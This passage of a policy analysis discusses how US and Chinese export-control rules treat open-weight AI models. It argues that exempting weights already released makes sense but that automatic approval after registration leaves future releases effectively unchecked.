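Open-weight models are a problem for all three triggers. The Diffusion Rule exempted them, and a letter like Lutnick's would be hard to apply to weights already online, because the EAR excludes most published technology. The Chinese draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. According to Rong, three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, exceed the draft's limit of two trillion weights. Only ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would cover the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro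 ranks in the world's top ten, but all its weights are published, so the draft would not restrict it in practice either.

Restricting weights that thousands of people have already downloaded would be pointless, so the exemption for existing releases is justified. That reason does not apply to future releases, because a government can still act before the weights are public. Under the Chinese draft, a company that wants to release restricted AI technology openly would get automatic approval, and the interim rules already require registration in some cases. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, then released their technology openly and licensed it abroad. Registration gives officials notice of a release, so they could test the model first. But if approval is automatic, a bad test result would not by itself stop the release, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards.
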